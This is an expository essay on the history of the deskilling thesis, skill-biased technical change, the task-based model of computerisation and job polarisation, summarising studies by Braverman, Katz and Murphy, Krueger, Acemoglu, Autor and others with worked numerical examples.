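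Cohn looked for deskilling in clerks' pay. Between 1909 and 1929, the real pay of male clerks in Britain held steady and that of female clerks rose substantially, although the later survey covered only London. At the Great Western Railway, average real pay for office staff more than doubled between 1870 and 1933. In the Post Office, it more than tripled for telegraph workers but rose much less in the money-order department. These increases are weak evidence about skill, because real wages rose across the British economy over the same period and both the railway and parts of the Post Office were heavily unionised.

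The job ladders are better evidence, because a general rise in pay would not create more senior posts. Cohn calculated the share of railway office jobs above entry level. Nearly all the boys who joined as junior clerks moved into the lowest adult grade after an examination. The share rose from 71% to 83% if that grade counts as a promotion, and from 4% to 40% if it counts as entry level. In the Post Office, the share rose in the telegraph offices and the Savings Bank but fell in the accounts and money-order departments and the registry.

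The new office equipment also had mixed effects. Filing systems probably reduced the skill of record-keeping, and adding machines removed the need to do long calculations accurately by hand. But clerks learned shorthand, typing and how to use slide rules, and the postage meter only replaced licking stamps, which took little skill. Cohn concludes that clerical skill stayed roughly constant overall. This is evidence against the general deskilling trend Braverman described, though particular departments may still have been deskilled.

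### Case studies and national figures

Braverman's book led to many studies of single industries. Cohn mentions a 1979 collection edited by Andrew Zimbalist, in which specialists described many cases of new technology undermining skill. National studies found much less deskilling. Wolff's *Technology and the Demand for Skills* (1995) applied skill ratings from the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* to American employment from 1950 to 1990. The average complexity of jobs rose by 16% and the interpersonal skill they required rose by 7%, while the manual skill they required fell by 2%. Most of the growth in complexity came before 1980, and it was fastest in the 1960s, when professional jobs were also growing rapidly.

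These results don't necessarily conflict with the case studies. Wolff's figures measure only the mix of jobs, because each occupation keeps the same rating for forty years. Wolff defends this by noting that the census creates a new occupation when a job changes substantially, and that its list grew from 277 occupations in 1960 to 505 in 1980. But to compare the decades, Wolff had to merge these into 267 consistent categories, which seems to remove much of the benefit of the added occupations.

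Case studies have the opposite weakness. Researchers often choose a workplace because it has changed dramatically, and they may see only the workers whose jobs were altered. Someone who studied numerical control from the shop floor would see machinists become machine operators. A national study would also count the parts programmers, who might be in another building, and the people who designed the control units, who would be in another firm.

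A few studies tried to measure changes in job content across the economy. Wolff cites a 1966 study by Horowitz and Herrnstadt and a review by Spenner, and concludes that some occupations had gained skill and others had lost it, with a small net effect. Yet in a later review of research on technology and skill, Spenner found only one study that measured technology. Adler and Borys describe this study, which Eva Mueller and colleagues published in 1969. From a national sample of 2,662 jobs, Mueller's team identified 228 in which the same worker had stayed for five years and had received new machinery. These workers generally reported more skill and influence. But firms may be more likely to replace workers whose jobs have become simpler, and the comparison excluded anyone who was replaced, so the result may mainly describe the people who did well.

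### The American workforce in 1980

Adler and Borys tried to avoid this problem by comparing industries at a single date. Their data, from the 1980 census, covered 20.3 million manufacturing workers in 8,940 combinations of industry and occupation. They measured mechanisation by the value of equipment per worker and took skill ratings from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. Jobs in more mechanised industries were more complex and involved slightly more dealing with people. They also involved less manual skill and craftwork and, unexpectedly, worse physical conditions.

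They then used a survey of 3,788 business units to test Blauner's prediction that continuous-process plants would reverse the effects of the assembly line. They found no reversal. Among workers who were neither managers nor professionals, craftwork was less common in continuous-process industries than in assembly industries. Moving from assembly to continuous processes generally affected work in the same direction as moving from small batches to assembly.

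Adler and Borys's overall finding of slight upgrading needs some care because it uses wages as weights. Among non-managerial workers, the craft element of a job was associated with lower pay after controlling for the job's complexity, so the calculation counted the loss of craftwork as an improvement. This is reasonable if skill means whatever employers pay for, but Braverman would hardly have accepted that definition. Greater complexity also contributed to the upgrading, so the result doesn't depend only on how craftwork was counted. Adler and Borys concluded that deskilling had occurred in manual work but that the thesis did not extend to work in general.

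Even that conclusion is partly about the mix of jobs, because the study gives a machinist the same rating in a highly mechanised industry as in any other. It can therefore show only that mechanised industries employ different occupations. The correlations were also small. Adler and Borys attributed this to poor data but acknowledged that a contextualist could read it as a sign that mechanisation has little consistent effect.

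An upgrading trend can also end. Vallas (1988), in *New Technology, Job Content, and Worker Alienation*, studied the American communications industry, which was already highly automated and was adjusting to competition. Official statistics and survey data pointed to upgrading between 1950 and 1980. For the years after that, Vallas found that jobs in more automated workplaces gave workers less autonomy and made fewer conceptual demands. The effects differed between occupations, and comparing workplaces gives weaker evidence of a trend than observing the same ones repeatedly. Managers may also have tightened control because of increased competition rather than the machines. Still, Vallas's finding makes it risky to extend Bell's prediction from one generation of technology to the next.

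### Craftsmen in 86 countries

The best recent evidence for Braverman's view concerns craftsmen, the workers he worried about most. Kunst compared craftsmen, such as loom adjusters, with other production workers, such as loom operators. The two groups had similar schooling, but craftsmen had learned more on the job. In the 1950s, craftsmen earned on average about 37 percentage points more than other production workers across 86 countries. By the 2000s the difference was about 9 points, and it had fallen in rich, middle-income and poor countries.

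Kunst found that as craftsmen's pay fell, employers also used fewer of them relative to other production workers. In 44 countries with suitable data, the ratio of craftsmen to other production workers averaged 4.9 at the first observation, typically in the 1970s, and 1.4 at the last, typically around 2009. It fell in 38 of those countries. The most likely explanation is that employers needed less craft skill. If pay had fallen only because craftsmen became more plentiful or their unions became weaker, employers should have hired relatively more of them, because they were cheaper.

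Kunst compared both groups with occupations outside manufacturing and found that craftsmen's relative wages had fallen, while other production workers' had not risen. This suggests that the pay gap between them did not narrow simply because the remaining production jobs had become more skilled. Within countries, the changes in craftsmen's pay and employment were also associated with increases in capital per worker, as we would expect if machines were replacing craft tasks.

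Kunst's figures and those of Goldin and Katz can both be true. A factory that replaces craftsmen with machine operators and hires engineers can raise the average education of its staff while reducing the value of a long apprenticeship. The average skill of the workforce doesn't show this loss, and a displaced craftsman usually can't become one of the engineers.

### British jobs since 1986

In Britain, the Skills and Employment Survey shows that the qualifications required for jobs rose while workers' discretion fell. Gallie and colleagues report that discretion fell sharply between 1992 and 2001, stayed level until 2012 and then fell further by 2024. The survey counts people as having high discretion only if their answers about their influence average close to "a great deal". The latest wave includes interviews with 2,824 people, about a third of those selected.

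The latest wave may reflect some early effects of AI. Henseke, Davies and colleagues found in *What Drives AI and Robot Adoption* that 20% of British workers used software that incorporated AI in 2024. But workers' discretion began to fall thirty years earlier, so AI can't have started the decline.

Required qualifications may exaggerate the increase in skill, but other survey answers make general deskilling unlikely. Davies and colleagues report that since 1997 about half of workers have consistently said their job takes six months or more to learn to do well. Between 2001 and 2024, the share who felt they had too little opportunity to use their knowledge and skills fell from 18% to 9%, and more people said their work required them to help colleagues learn. However, the share who considered skills in dealing with clients very important fell from 49% to 38% between 2012 and 2024, perhaps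 partly because customers now use websites and chatbots.

Between 2012 and 2017, discretion fell most clearly in less skilled jobs. From 2017 to 2024 it fell in highly skilled jobs as well, with especially large declines among associate professionals (a group that includes technicians), carers and sales staff. This fits Braverman's account of lost control better than his account of lost knowledge. But the survey's trends don't identify the cause. A care worker may lose discretion because of a new computer system, a tighter budget or a regulator's rules.

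### Which version of the deskilling thesis survived?

The historical record does not support the claim that capitalism lowers the skill of the whole workforce. Adler (2004), in *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production*, notes that professional and technical workers grew from 4% of the American workforce in 1900 to 16% in 2000, while operatives and non-farm labourers fell from 26% to 12%. Over the century, the share of 17-year-olds who had finished high school rose from 6% to more than 80%. Employers nevertheless continued to pay educated workers more, which would be surprising if they had needed less and less education.

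Braverman had anticipated such figures and objected that they leave out the practical knowledge of farmers, count factory operatives as semi-skilled merely because they use machines, and don't show the decline of skill within crafts. Adler accepts that these objections have some merit. The one about farmers is especially important, because farm work made up 38% of American jobs in 1900 and 4% in 2000. But Adler doubts that the objections are enough to turn so large a change in the figures into a general loss of skill, and reports that no study with an independent measure of skill had found such a loss.

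Adler would go further and stop treating autonomy as a measure of skill. In this view, the independent craftsman gave way to people who depend on one another's work, and cooperation can require as much ability as independence. That may be true, but the British surveys show little sign that groups gained the control that individuals lost. The share of employees in teams with significant influence over their own tasks never exceeded 22%, and it was no higher in 2024 than in 2001. In 2024, 74% of employees said their employer held consultative meetings, but only 28% thought they could influence decisions that affected their work.

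Braverman's successors, who call their approach labour process theory, have mostly given up the general claim of deskilling. Adler quotes two of them, Chris Smith and Paul Thompson, who wrote in 1999 that the theory was "not dependent on deskilling or Taylorism". Labour process theorists have kept the ideas that competition forces employers to keep changing how people work, and that workers and employers struggle over the results. These ideas are much easier to reconcile with the evidence, but they are also compatible with almost any outcome, including a long rise in skill.

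A narrower version of the deskilling thesis is more informative and still fits the record. When employers divide and mechanise production, they need less all-round manual craft skill, and the skilled jobs that appear elsewhere mostly go to people other than the craft workers. Workers can also lose control over jobs that still require a lot of knowledge. Braverman expected knowledge and control to disappear together, but in Britain since the 1990s, workers' discretion has fallen without a matching fall in the knowledge their jobs require.

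## Why did economists conclude that computers favour skilled workers?

While craft skill was losing value, employers were paying more and more for education. American college graduates earned 38% more than high school graduates in 1979 and 55% more in 1989, according to *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (Krueger, 1991). This was puzzling because graduates were also becoming more plentiful, which should have made them cheaper to hire. *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987* (Katz and Murphy, 1992) found that the supply of college labour grew about 4.5% a year faster than the supply of high school labour, a rate that nearly triples the ratio between them in 24 years.

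Economists inferred that demand for graduates had grown at least as fast as supply. Many attributed this to skill-biased technical change, which raises demand for skilled workers relative to less skilled ones. "Skilled" here usually means having a degree. The claim is therefore about which people employers want to hire, and it could be true whether a clerk's job became easier or harder.

### The race between education and technology

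In the 1970s the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described a race between education and technology. Technology raises the demand for educated workers, while schools and colleges raise the supply. The skill premium, the ratio of skilled to less skilled workers' wages, rises when demand grows faster than supply and falls when supply grows faster. Goldin and Katz used this idea to explain the history of American wages in *Long-Run Changes in the US Wage Structure*. Pay differences narrowed between 1910 and 1950, after access to public high schools had widened, and grew rapidly in the 1980s. Differences in pay between levels of education account for most of the increase in inequality since 1980.

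The race between the supply of graduates and the demand for them could also explain why their wage premium fell in the 1970s. Among workers in their first five years after education, graduates earned 1.61 times as much as high school graduates in 1969, 1.44 times as much in 1979 and 1.82 times as much in 1987. Katz and Murphy found that the relative supply of graduates grew unusually fast in the 1970s and more slowly in the 1980s. Demand could therefore have grown steadily throughout, with no sudden push from computers. If technology were the only influence, it would have had to lower the relative demand for graduates in the 1970s and then raise it again in the 1980s.

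A change in who went to college is unlikely to be the main explanation for the rise and fall in the college wage premium. If colleges admitted weaker students in the 1970s, the average graduate would have earned less even if employers paid the same for a given level of ability. But Katz and Murphy followed people born in the same years, whose education was mostly complete, and found that the premium rose and fell within these groups too.

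### Katz and Murphy's model

Katz and Murphy used 25 annual surveys covering about 1.4 million workers. They combined everyone into two kinds of labour, college and high school. A person who had attended college without finishing a degree counted as 0.69 of a high school graduate and 0.29 of a college graduate, because such workers' pay had moved roughly like that mixture. Economists often write the model as:

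log W = ((s − 1)/s) × log T − (1/s) × log L

W is the skill premium, a college graduate's wage divided by a high school graduate's. L is relative supply, college labour divided by high school labour. T is relative technology, or how much technology makes an hour of college labour produce compared with an hour of high school labour. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily employers can replace one kind of labour with the other. If college graduates' relative wage rises by 1%, employers cut the ratio of college graduates to other workers by about s%. The logarithms are natural.

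Technology that makes graduates more productive has two opposite effects on their pay. It makes each graduate worth more to an employer, but it also lets fewer graduates do the same work. When s is above 1, the first effect is larger because employers can use the extra graduate output in place of other workers' output. When s is below 1, the second effect is larger and the premium falls, so technology that helps graduates most isn't skill-biased in its effect on demand.

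Suppose s is 1.4 and the relative supply of graduates doubles. The log premium falls by the logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by 1.4, or about 0.50. A graduate who used to earn 80% more than a high school graduate would now earn only about 10% more. To keep the premium unchanged, the technology term must rise by 0.50. Since (s − 1)/s is about 0.29, log T has to rise by about 1.73, which is a 5.7-fold increase in relative technology, approximately.

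Katz and Murphy estimated s by assuming that demand for graduates had grown at a constant rate. They found that each 1% increase in relative supply lowered the premium by about 0.71%, which implies an s of 1.41. The fitted premium tracked the actual one fairly well, except from the late 1970s to the early 1980s. Katz and Murphy were somewhat sceptical of the estimate because it rested on 25 yearly observations that were not independent. Even if the observations had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for s would run from about 1.0 to 2.4, and the technology the model requires varies enormously over that range.

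| Elasticity s | Fall in log premium if relative supply doubles | Rise in relative technology needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.58 | 32-fold |
| 1.4 | 0.50 | 5.7-fold |
| 2.0 | 0.35 | 2-fold |
| 2.4 | 0.29 | 1.6-fold |

Whether demand growth appears to have sped up also depends on s. With a low elasticity, Katz and Murphy's figures imply fairly steady growth in demand. With a moderate or high one, they imply that growth slowed in the 1970s and accelerated greatly in the 1980s. In *Technical Change, Inequality, and the Labor Market*, Acemoglu (2002) favoured acceleration, partly because overall wage inequality began rising in the early 1970s, when graduates' relative pay was falling. Much of that rise was among people with the same education and experience. But Katz and Murphy took the difference in timing as a sign that inequality among similar workers and the pay gap between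 graduates and others were distinct phenomena. If so, the first is weak evidence about demand for graduates.

Demand for graduates could also have grown for reasons other than technology. Employment had moved towards industries and occupations that used more graduates, and Katz and Murphy calculated that these measured shifts explained about a third of the growth in demand. Foreign trade explained little. Even if imports displaced only production workers, trade raised demand for male graduates by just 1.5% between 1979 and 1985. Most of the growth happened within narrowly defined sectors, where Katz and Murphy thought technical change was the likely cause. That was a reasonable guess, but their data did not measure the technology that firms used.

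### Were computer users paid for their computer skills?

Krueger ran a more direct test, using American surveys from 1984 and 1989 that asked workers whether they used a computer at work. The share who did rose from 25% to 37%. In 1989 users earned 38% more than non-users. The difference fell to about 21% when Krueger adjusted for education, experience, sex and other characteristics, and to 14% with detailed controls for occupation as well. Krueger concluded that using a computer raised pay by roughly 10 to 15%.

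College graduates were about twice as likely as high school graduates to use computers, so this premium could help explain the rising return to education. Each extra year of schooling went with about 7.6% more pay in 1984 and 8.6% more in 1989. When Krueger held computer use constant, the figures were 6.9% and 7.5%, so the increase shrank from 1 percentage point to 0.6. Across versions of this calculation, the spread of computers accounted for between a third and a half of the increase in the return to education.

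Employers may have given computers to people who would have been well paid anyway, so Krueger tested for this in several ways. People who used a computer only at work earned about 18% more than people who used none, while those who used one only at home earned about 7% more, so a general aptitude for computers didn't seem to explain the premium for using one at work. Among young high school graduates, that premium was still around 11% after Krueger controlled for their grades and test scores. But higher test scores went with slightly lower pay in that sample, which suggests that they were a poor measure of whatever ability employers rewarded.

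In *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (1997), the economists John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke repeated the exercise with German surveys that asked about many other tools. They found a wage premium for computer use close to the American one, but also large premiums for using calculators, telephones and pencils, and for sitting down at work. Using a pencil presumably did not itself raise pay. Pencil users were more likely to have well-paid jobs or unmeasured abilities that employers rewarded, and the same could be true of computer users.

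This is a strong objection to Krueger's estimate, and so to the claim that computer use explains a third to a half of the rising return to education. Krueger's best reply is evidence about secretaries, whose jobs are more alike. Secretaries who used computers earned about 9% more in 1989. Temporary employment agencies that Krueger surveyed by telephone also quoted average rates of $12.77 an hour for secretaries with computer skills and $9.14 for otherwise identical ones without. Agencies often paid for the training, so they must have expected a return. This is evidence that employers valued word processing in 1991, but they may have been paying graduates for something else.

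The pencil result also does not undermine much of the broader theory. A manager can become more valuable because a clerk's computer produces better sales figures, even if the manager never uses a computer. Comparing users with non-users misses such effects, as Krueger acknowledged. In *Computing Inequality*, Autor, Katz and Krueger compared industries instead. They found, in four data sets, that workers' skill levels had risen faster in industries that used computers more intensively. This comparison does not depend on which workers use the computers, but industries that were already hiring more graduates may also have bought more computers.

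The timing is harder to reconcile with the theory. In 1984 fewer than 10% of American workplaces had a personal computer, yet inequality had already risen sharply. *Computers and the Wage Structure*, by Handel, found that most of the growth in inequality after 1979 came in the early 1980s, too early for computers to have been the main cause. David Card and John DiNardo, in *Skill-Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality* (2002), added that inequality stabilised in the 1990s even though computers kept advancing. They also pointed out that the theory didn't explain changes in the pay gaps between men and women or between black and white workers.

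The federal minimum wage stayed at $3.35 an hour from 1981 until 1990 while prices rose, which fits the pay changes of the early 1980s better than the spread of computers does. This could explain much of the fall in pay at the bottom, but it can't easily explain why the real pay of young male graduates rose by about 11% between 1979 and 1987. The timing is also less of a problem for the computer explanation than the figures for personal computers suggest, because older mainframes were already in use and a quarter of workers used some kind of computer in 1984. The evidence seems to fit a gradual rise in demand for graduates better than a sudden computer revolution that changed everyone's pay.

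### Computers and reorganised firms

Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) argued in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* that a firm gains little from installing computers unless it also reorganises its work and offers new or better services. They argued that these three changes together raise the demand for skill.

The working paper of the same title gives the example of a department that collects money from customers. Software can match payments to bills, which replaces some clerical work. It also records who pays late, so a salesperson can check a customer's credit while making a sale. Someone has to decide what to do with this new information. Similarly, bar-code scanners saved supermarkets some of their cashiers' time, but supermarkets gained far more by analysing the sales data to plan stock, prices and promotions. A scanner can therefore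 make a cashier's job easier and also create work for an analyst at head office.

Bresnahan and colleagues found that firms which adopted the three changes tended to employ more skilled workers, and that computers had a larger effect on demand for labour where firms had also reorganised. Managers generally told them that computers raised both skill requirements and workers' autonomy. These findings are better evidence of how computers could favour skill than a comparison of individual wages, but firms that already had educated staff may have found it easier to reorganise. The managers' view of autonomy is also hard to reconcile with the fall in British workers' discretion during the 1990s. The difference may be partly because the research covered different countries and asked different questions, but managers may also have been describing the jobs they intended to create when they bought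 the system, rather than the jobs that resulted.

### Why inventors might favour skilled workers

Computers may have favoured graduates, but nineteenth-century factories had often replaced skilled artisans with less skilled operatives. A theory that machinery naturally needs skill can't explain this. Acemoglu's explanation, called directed technical change, is that inventors respond to profit. A machine designed for skilled workers sells better when there are more skilled workers to use it, so inventors develop machines that make plentiful kinds of labour more productive.

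In nineteenth-century England, migrants from the countryside and Ireland gave city employers a large supply of unskilled labour. Acemoglu argues that this made it profitable to develop methods that unskilled people could use. In the twentieth century, the supply of educated workers grew and inventors turned to technology that complemented them. Braverman also thought that employers' interests shaped machinery, but he meant their interest in controlling workers. In Acemoglu's account, the size of the market for a machine matters instead, and this can favour either skilled or unskilled workers.

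*Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?* (Acemoglu, 1998) applied the idea to the puzzle of the 1980s. The large increase in graduates in the 1970s lowered their wage premium at first. It also enlarged the market for tools that graduates use, so inventors developed more such tools and the premium recovered, perhaps to above its original level. This would explain why demand for graduates appeared to accelerate soon after supply did. The explanation doesn't require faster technical progress overall, which fits the slow growth of American productivity at the time.

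Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* shows that the premium can end up higher only if the elasticity of substitution is large enough, above 2 in the simplest version of the model. With an elasticity of 1.4, doubling the relative supply of graduates would induce only about a 1.3-fold rise in relative technology, but keeping the premium steady would take a 5.7-fold rise. The log premium would still fall by about 0.42 in the long run, compared with 0.50 if technology didn't respond. The induced rise in technology is larger if past inventions for graduates make further ones easier, but that assumption about research can't be tested with wage data.

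The historical evidence is also suggestive at best. Acemoglu acknowledges that detailed statistics on nineteenth-century technology are scarce, and the factories that displaced artisans may have needed more engineers and managers. Inventors also have a reason to save on whichever workers are expensive, as Babbage's argument about craftsmen implied. In the model, the size of the market outweighs this incentive when s is above 1.

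### Two kinds of worker and no tasks

Katz and Murphy's T is whatever value makes the formula fit the wages. If unions weaken and high school graduates' pay falls, the premium rises, and T rises as if technology had improved for college graduates, unless the researcher accounts for unions separately. Citing the rise in T as proof that technology raised the premium would therefore be circular. Researchers looked for independent evidence by studying computers and firms, but none of these studies measured T.

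The model also doesn't include tasks. A computer that calculates an invoice and one that helps an engineer test a design both appear only as changes in the relative productivity of two groups of workers. A machinist and a warehouse labourer who both left school at eighteen count as the same kind of labour, apart from their pay. If a factory replaces the machinist with a less skilled operator, the model can't show the loss of craft skill, even though Kunst's figures suggest that such losses were widespread.

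Falling wages are also hard to explain with this model. Better technology for graduates should raise everyone's pay, though not equally, because high school workers become more valuable when they work alongside more productive graduates, or more of them. Yet among American men with a high school education and no more than five years' experience, real weekly pay fell by about 18% between 1979 and 1987. The model could produce that result only if technology had made these workers less productive, and nothing in the model explains why it would.

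A model that divides workers into graduates and everyone else can show the pay gap between the two groups widening or narrowing, but it has no middle group. Goldin and Katz describe American wages since the late 1980s as "polarizing", with pay in the middle falling relative to both the top and the bottom. The number of middle-paid jobs was also shrinking.

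## What changes when a job is treated as a bundle of tasks?

The theory of skill-biased technical change doesn't explain why computers should favour graduates. Autor, Levy and Murnane looked for the reason in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) by treating a job as a bundle of tasks and considering which of those tasks a computer could perform.

A routine task is one that a machine can do by following explicit programmed instructions, such as calculating a payroll or moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line. A task is nonroutine if people can do it but nobody understands how they do it well enough to program it. "Routine" doesn't mean easy or dull. Long multiplication is routine even though many people find it difficult, while reading a scrawled cheque, which is easy for most adults, was nonroutine in 2003. The boundary between routine and nonroutine tasks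 moves as technology improves, which matters for AI systems that learn from examples instead of written rules.

Autor, Levy and Murnane also separated manual tasks from cognitive ones, which gives four kinds of work.

| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Bookkeeper: computers replace much of the work | Lawyer: computers make the work more productive |
| Manual | Assembly worker: computer-controlled machines replace much of the work | Janitor: computers have little effect |

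They divided nonroutine cognitive tasks further into analytic ones, such as forming a hypothesis, and interactive ones, such as managing or persuading people.

Most jobs mix several kinds of task. Cash machines took over much of what bank tellers did, although they couldn't verify a signature or make conversation while counting out money. The model describes which tasks people stop doing, but not how managers regroup the remaining tasks into jobs. The same three economists studied that separately in a bank.

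### What happens when computers get cheaper

The model's production function is:

Q = (R + C)^(1 − b) × N^b

Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computer capital and N is nonroutine labour. b, between 0 and 1, is the share of income that goes to nonroutine labour. The formula adds R and C because it assumes a unit of computing does exactly the same work as a unit of routine labour. N enters separately because routine and nonroutine work each make the other more productive. A lawyer, for example, can write a better argument after a computer has searched thousands of old cases. The formula leaves out nonroutine manual work, which computers were expected to affect little.

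Suppose b is 0.5 and the economy uses one unit of routine input for each unit of nonroutine labour. Employers pay for each kind of work what one more unit would add to output, which is 0.5 for both. The price of computing then falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the routine wage falls with it, because nobody will pay a person more than a computer costs for the same work. Firms keep buying computers until another unit adds only 0.25 to output, which happens at four units of routine input for each unit of nonroutine labour.

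| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Routine input per unit of nonroutine labour | 1 | 4 |
| Routine wage | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Nonroutine wage | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Some workers then change jobs. A worker might be able to do one unit of routine work a day but only 0.3 units of nonroutine work. Before the change, this person earned 0.50 in a routine job and would have earned 0.15 in a nonroutine one. Afterwards the routine job pays 0.25 and the nonroutine job pays 0.30, so the worker switches but still earns less than before. The economy now uses more routine input than before but employs fewer people to provide it.

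Graduates gain in this model because they tend to be better at nonroutine tasks, not because they use computers. The assumption that computers and routine workers are perfect substitutes is extreme, but the argument holds as long as computers replace routine labour more easily than nonroutine labour.

### Did tasks change as the model predicts?

To test the model, Autor, Levy and Murnane chose one score from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* for each kind of task. They converted the scores into percentiles of the 1960 distribution, so the average for each task in 1960 was 50. The table shows how the averages changed as Americans switched occupations.

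| Task | Score used to measure it | Change, 1970 to 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | Mathematics required | +6.8 |
| Nonroutine interactive | Directing, controlling and planning | +11.5 |
| Routine cognitive | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | −8.7 |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | −4.3 |
| Nonroutine manual | Coordination of eye, hand and foot | −4.9 |

Both kinds of routine work had increased during the 1960s, so their decline began at about the time firms started to buy many computers. But the scores are only rough measures of the concepts in the model. Working to a fine tolerance isn't the same as following rules that a programmer could write down. A skilled machinist might score highly for "routine" work that took years to learn, so a fall in that score could reflect a loss of craft skill.

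Industries that relied most on routine tasks before computers arrived adopted computers faster. If the routine share of tasks in one industry was 10 percentage points higher than in another in 1960, the model predicted that the share of its workers using computers in 1997 would be about 13 points higher.

Tasks also changed most in the industries where computer use grew most. In the 1990s, routine cognitive work fell by 3.6 centiles a decade within the average industry. The estimates imply a fall of only 0.1 in an industry where computer use didn't grow. Task changes in the 1960s weren't significantly related to later computer use, which makes it less likely that these industries were already changing for other reasons. Growth in computer use can account for the average trend in the 1990s, but it explained only 4 to 12% of the variation between industries, depending on the task.

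Among workers with only a high school education, routine cognitive work fell by about 4 centiles a decade within industries between 1980 and 1998, and the growth of computer use accounted for all of the fall. These workers had moved into different occupations, so the change did not come simply from firms hiring more graduates.

Autor, Levy and Murnane compared the 1977 and 1991 editions of the *Dictionary* to measure changes within occupations. When an occupation's computer use grew by an extra 10 percentage points in a decade, its routine cognitive score fell by about 1.8 centiles more, and its interactive and analytic scores rose by about 0.6 and 0.3 centiles more. Routine manual scores showed no relationship with computer use. Secretarial work is a good example. In 1976 a government careers handbook described secretaries typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers, but by 2000 it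 described them training new staff and doing research on the internet.

The government's analysts had revised the descriptions of occupations that made up 73% of employment, choosing them partly because they expected the work to have changed. The study treated all other occupations as unchanged, so it may have missed some changes.

Autor, Levy and Murnane calculated that the task changes linked to computers could explain 60 to 90% of the growth in relative demand for graduates between 1980 and 1998. Almost 40% of the computers' contribution came from changes within occupations. They called the calculation illustrative, and it does need caution, because the changes they attributed to computers would have raised graduates' share of employment by about 3.7 percentage points a decade, while the task changes that actually took place would have raised it by only 2.4. Either other factors partly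 offset the effect of computers or the estimate overstates it.

### Job polarisation

The task model predicts that middle-paid jobs will shrink fastest, because the routine work computers can most easily do, such as bookkeeping and repetitive production, tends to be in the middle of the pay range. Cleaners and carers earn less, but computers can't easily do their work. If technology simply favoured skill, the lowest-paid jobs would shrink fastest instead. Goos and Manning (2003), in *Lousy and lovely jobs*, found that British employment had grown in the best-paid and worst-paid occupations. They called this job polarisation, in which high-paid and low-paid jobs grow while middle-paid jobs shrink. In the published version, Goos and Manning (2007) estimated that polarisation could explain half of the rise in inequality between high and middle earners since 1975, and a third of the rise between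 middle and low earners.

The pattern of American job growth changed between the 1980s and the 1990s. In *The Polarization of the U.S. Labor Market*, Autor, Katz and Kearney ranked occupations by their workers' schooling in 1980. During the 1980s, employment growth rose fairly steadily with skill, as the older theory predicts. In the 1990s, it was fastest at the top and slowest in the middle, with modest growth at the bottom. Wages followed a similar course. The gap between high earners and the median kept widening, while the gap between the median and low earners narrowed by about 4% between 1987 and 2004.

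To explain the change, Autor, Katz and Kearney added nonroutine manual work to the model. Computers can raise janitors' pay, because a more productive economy makes cleaning more valuable, or hold it down, because displaced clerks and factory workers may compete for cleaning jobs. While many people are leaving routine work, this competition can keep pay at the bottom low. Once computers have taken over all the routine tasks, no more workers are displaced, and cheaper computing raises pay at both the top and the bottom. The model can therefore produce rising inequality followed by polarisation. It doesn't predict when the change should come, so the timing in the United States only weakly supports it.

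Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, reported that sales, office, production and operative jobs fell from 60% of American employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012. Between 1993 and 2010, middle-wage occupations also lost 5 to 15 percentage points of employment share in all 16 European Union countries he examined, while low-wage occupations gained share in 14 of them. Because unions and minimum wages differ so much across these countries, the shifts probably had some cause in common, though this could include trade as well as computers.

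The growth of low-paid jobs is more disputed than the decline of middle-paid ones. Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt argued that low-wage service employment in the United States didn't begin to grow until the 2000s. Autor replied that their adjustments for changes in the official list of occupations produced odd results that other researchers had not found. Salvatori (2015), in *The anatomy of job polarisation in the UK*, pointed out a further problem for the theory, which is that American job growth in the 2000s was concentrated in low-paid jobs, without matching growth in high-paid ones.

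An occupation's current pay can also differ from its place in the ranking. *Job Polarisation in the UK* followed a single cohort of British people from 1981 to 2004. Their movements between occupations were consistent with the decline of routine work, but more of their jobs still paid middling wages than high or low ones. The cohort was ageing, and people tend to earn more in mid-career, so the result doesn't rule out polarisation in the whole workforce. It does suggest that traditionally middle-paid occupations can shrink without emptying the middle of the wage distribution.

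### Most of the change happened inside occupations

Polarisation is a composition effect, meaning a change in how many people hold each job. Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2019), in *The Evolution of Work in the United States*, studied how the jobs themselves had changed, using 7.8 million job advertisements from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe*. They counted words associated with each kind of task, such as "analyze" for nonroutine analytic work and "bookkeeping" for routine cognitive work. They also used a language model trained on the advertisements to find other words that employers used in similar contexts.

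Between 1950 and 2000, words for nonroutine analytic tasks rose from 2.9 to 5.5 per thousand, and words for interactive tasks rose from 5.0 to 7.1. Words for routine cognitive tasks fell from 2.0 to 0.9, and words for routine manual tasks fell from 0.9 to 0.06. About 88% of the overall change happened within job titles, and fixed occupational scores don't capture any of that within-title change.

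The finding that jobs changed a great deal is more certain than the exact share of that change that happened within job titles. Big-city newspapers carried too few advertisements for manual jobs, although Atalay and colleagues weighted their results to match national employment. Their list of words for routine manual tasks also included "operate" and "equipment", which employers could stop using without changing the work. When they used only the original word lists, the share was even higher, at 96%.

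The two sources disagree more seriously about routine cognitive work. Atalay and colleagues used their advertisements to repeat the 2003 study's analysis of shifts between occupations, and most of the trends matched. But routine cognitive work rose by 7.5 centiles between 1960 and 2000 in the advertisements, whereas the *Dictionary* scores had shown a fall of 5.6 by 1998. Routine cognitive words declined enough within job titles to outweigh that rise. Still, whether Americans moved out of routine office occupations seems to depend partly on how researchers define those occupations.

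The advertisements also complicate Braverman's account of the machinist. Mentions of computer numerical control, the successor to the tape-controlled machines he described, became common in machinists' advertisements after 1980. Between the 1980s and the 1990s, routine manual words in these advertisements fell from 5.5 to 3.4 per thousand, while nonroutine analytic words nearly doubled. Some employers may therefore have given machinists the planning that Braverman expected managers to take away. But advertisements cover only jobs that employers were trying to fill, so they leave out machinists whose jobs had disappeared or whose employers now called them operators.

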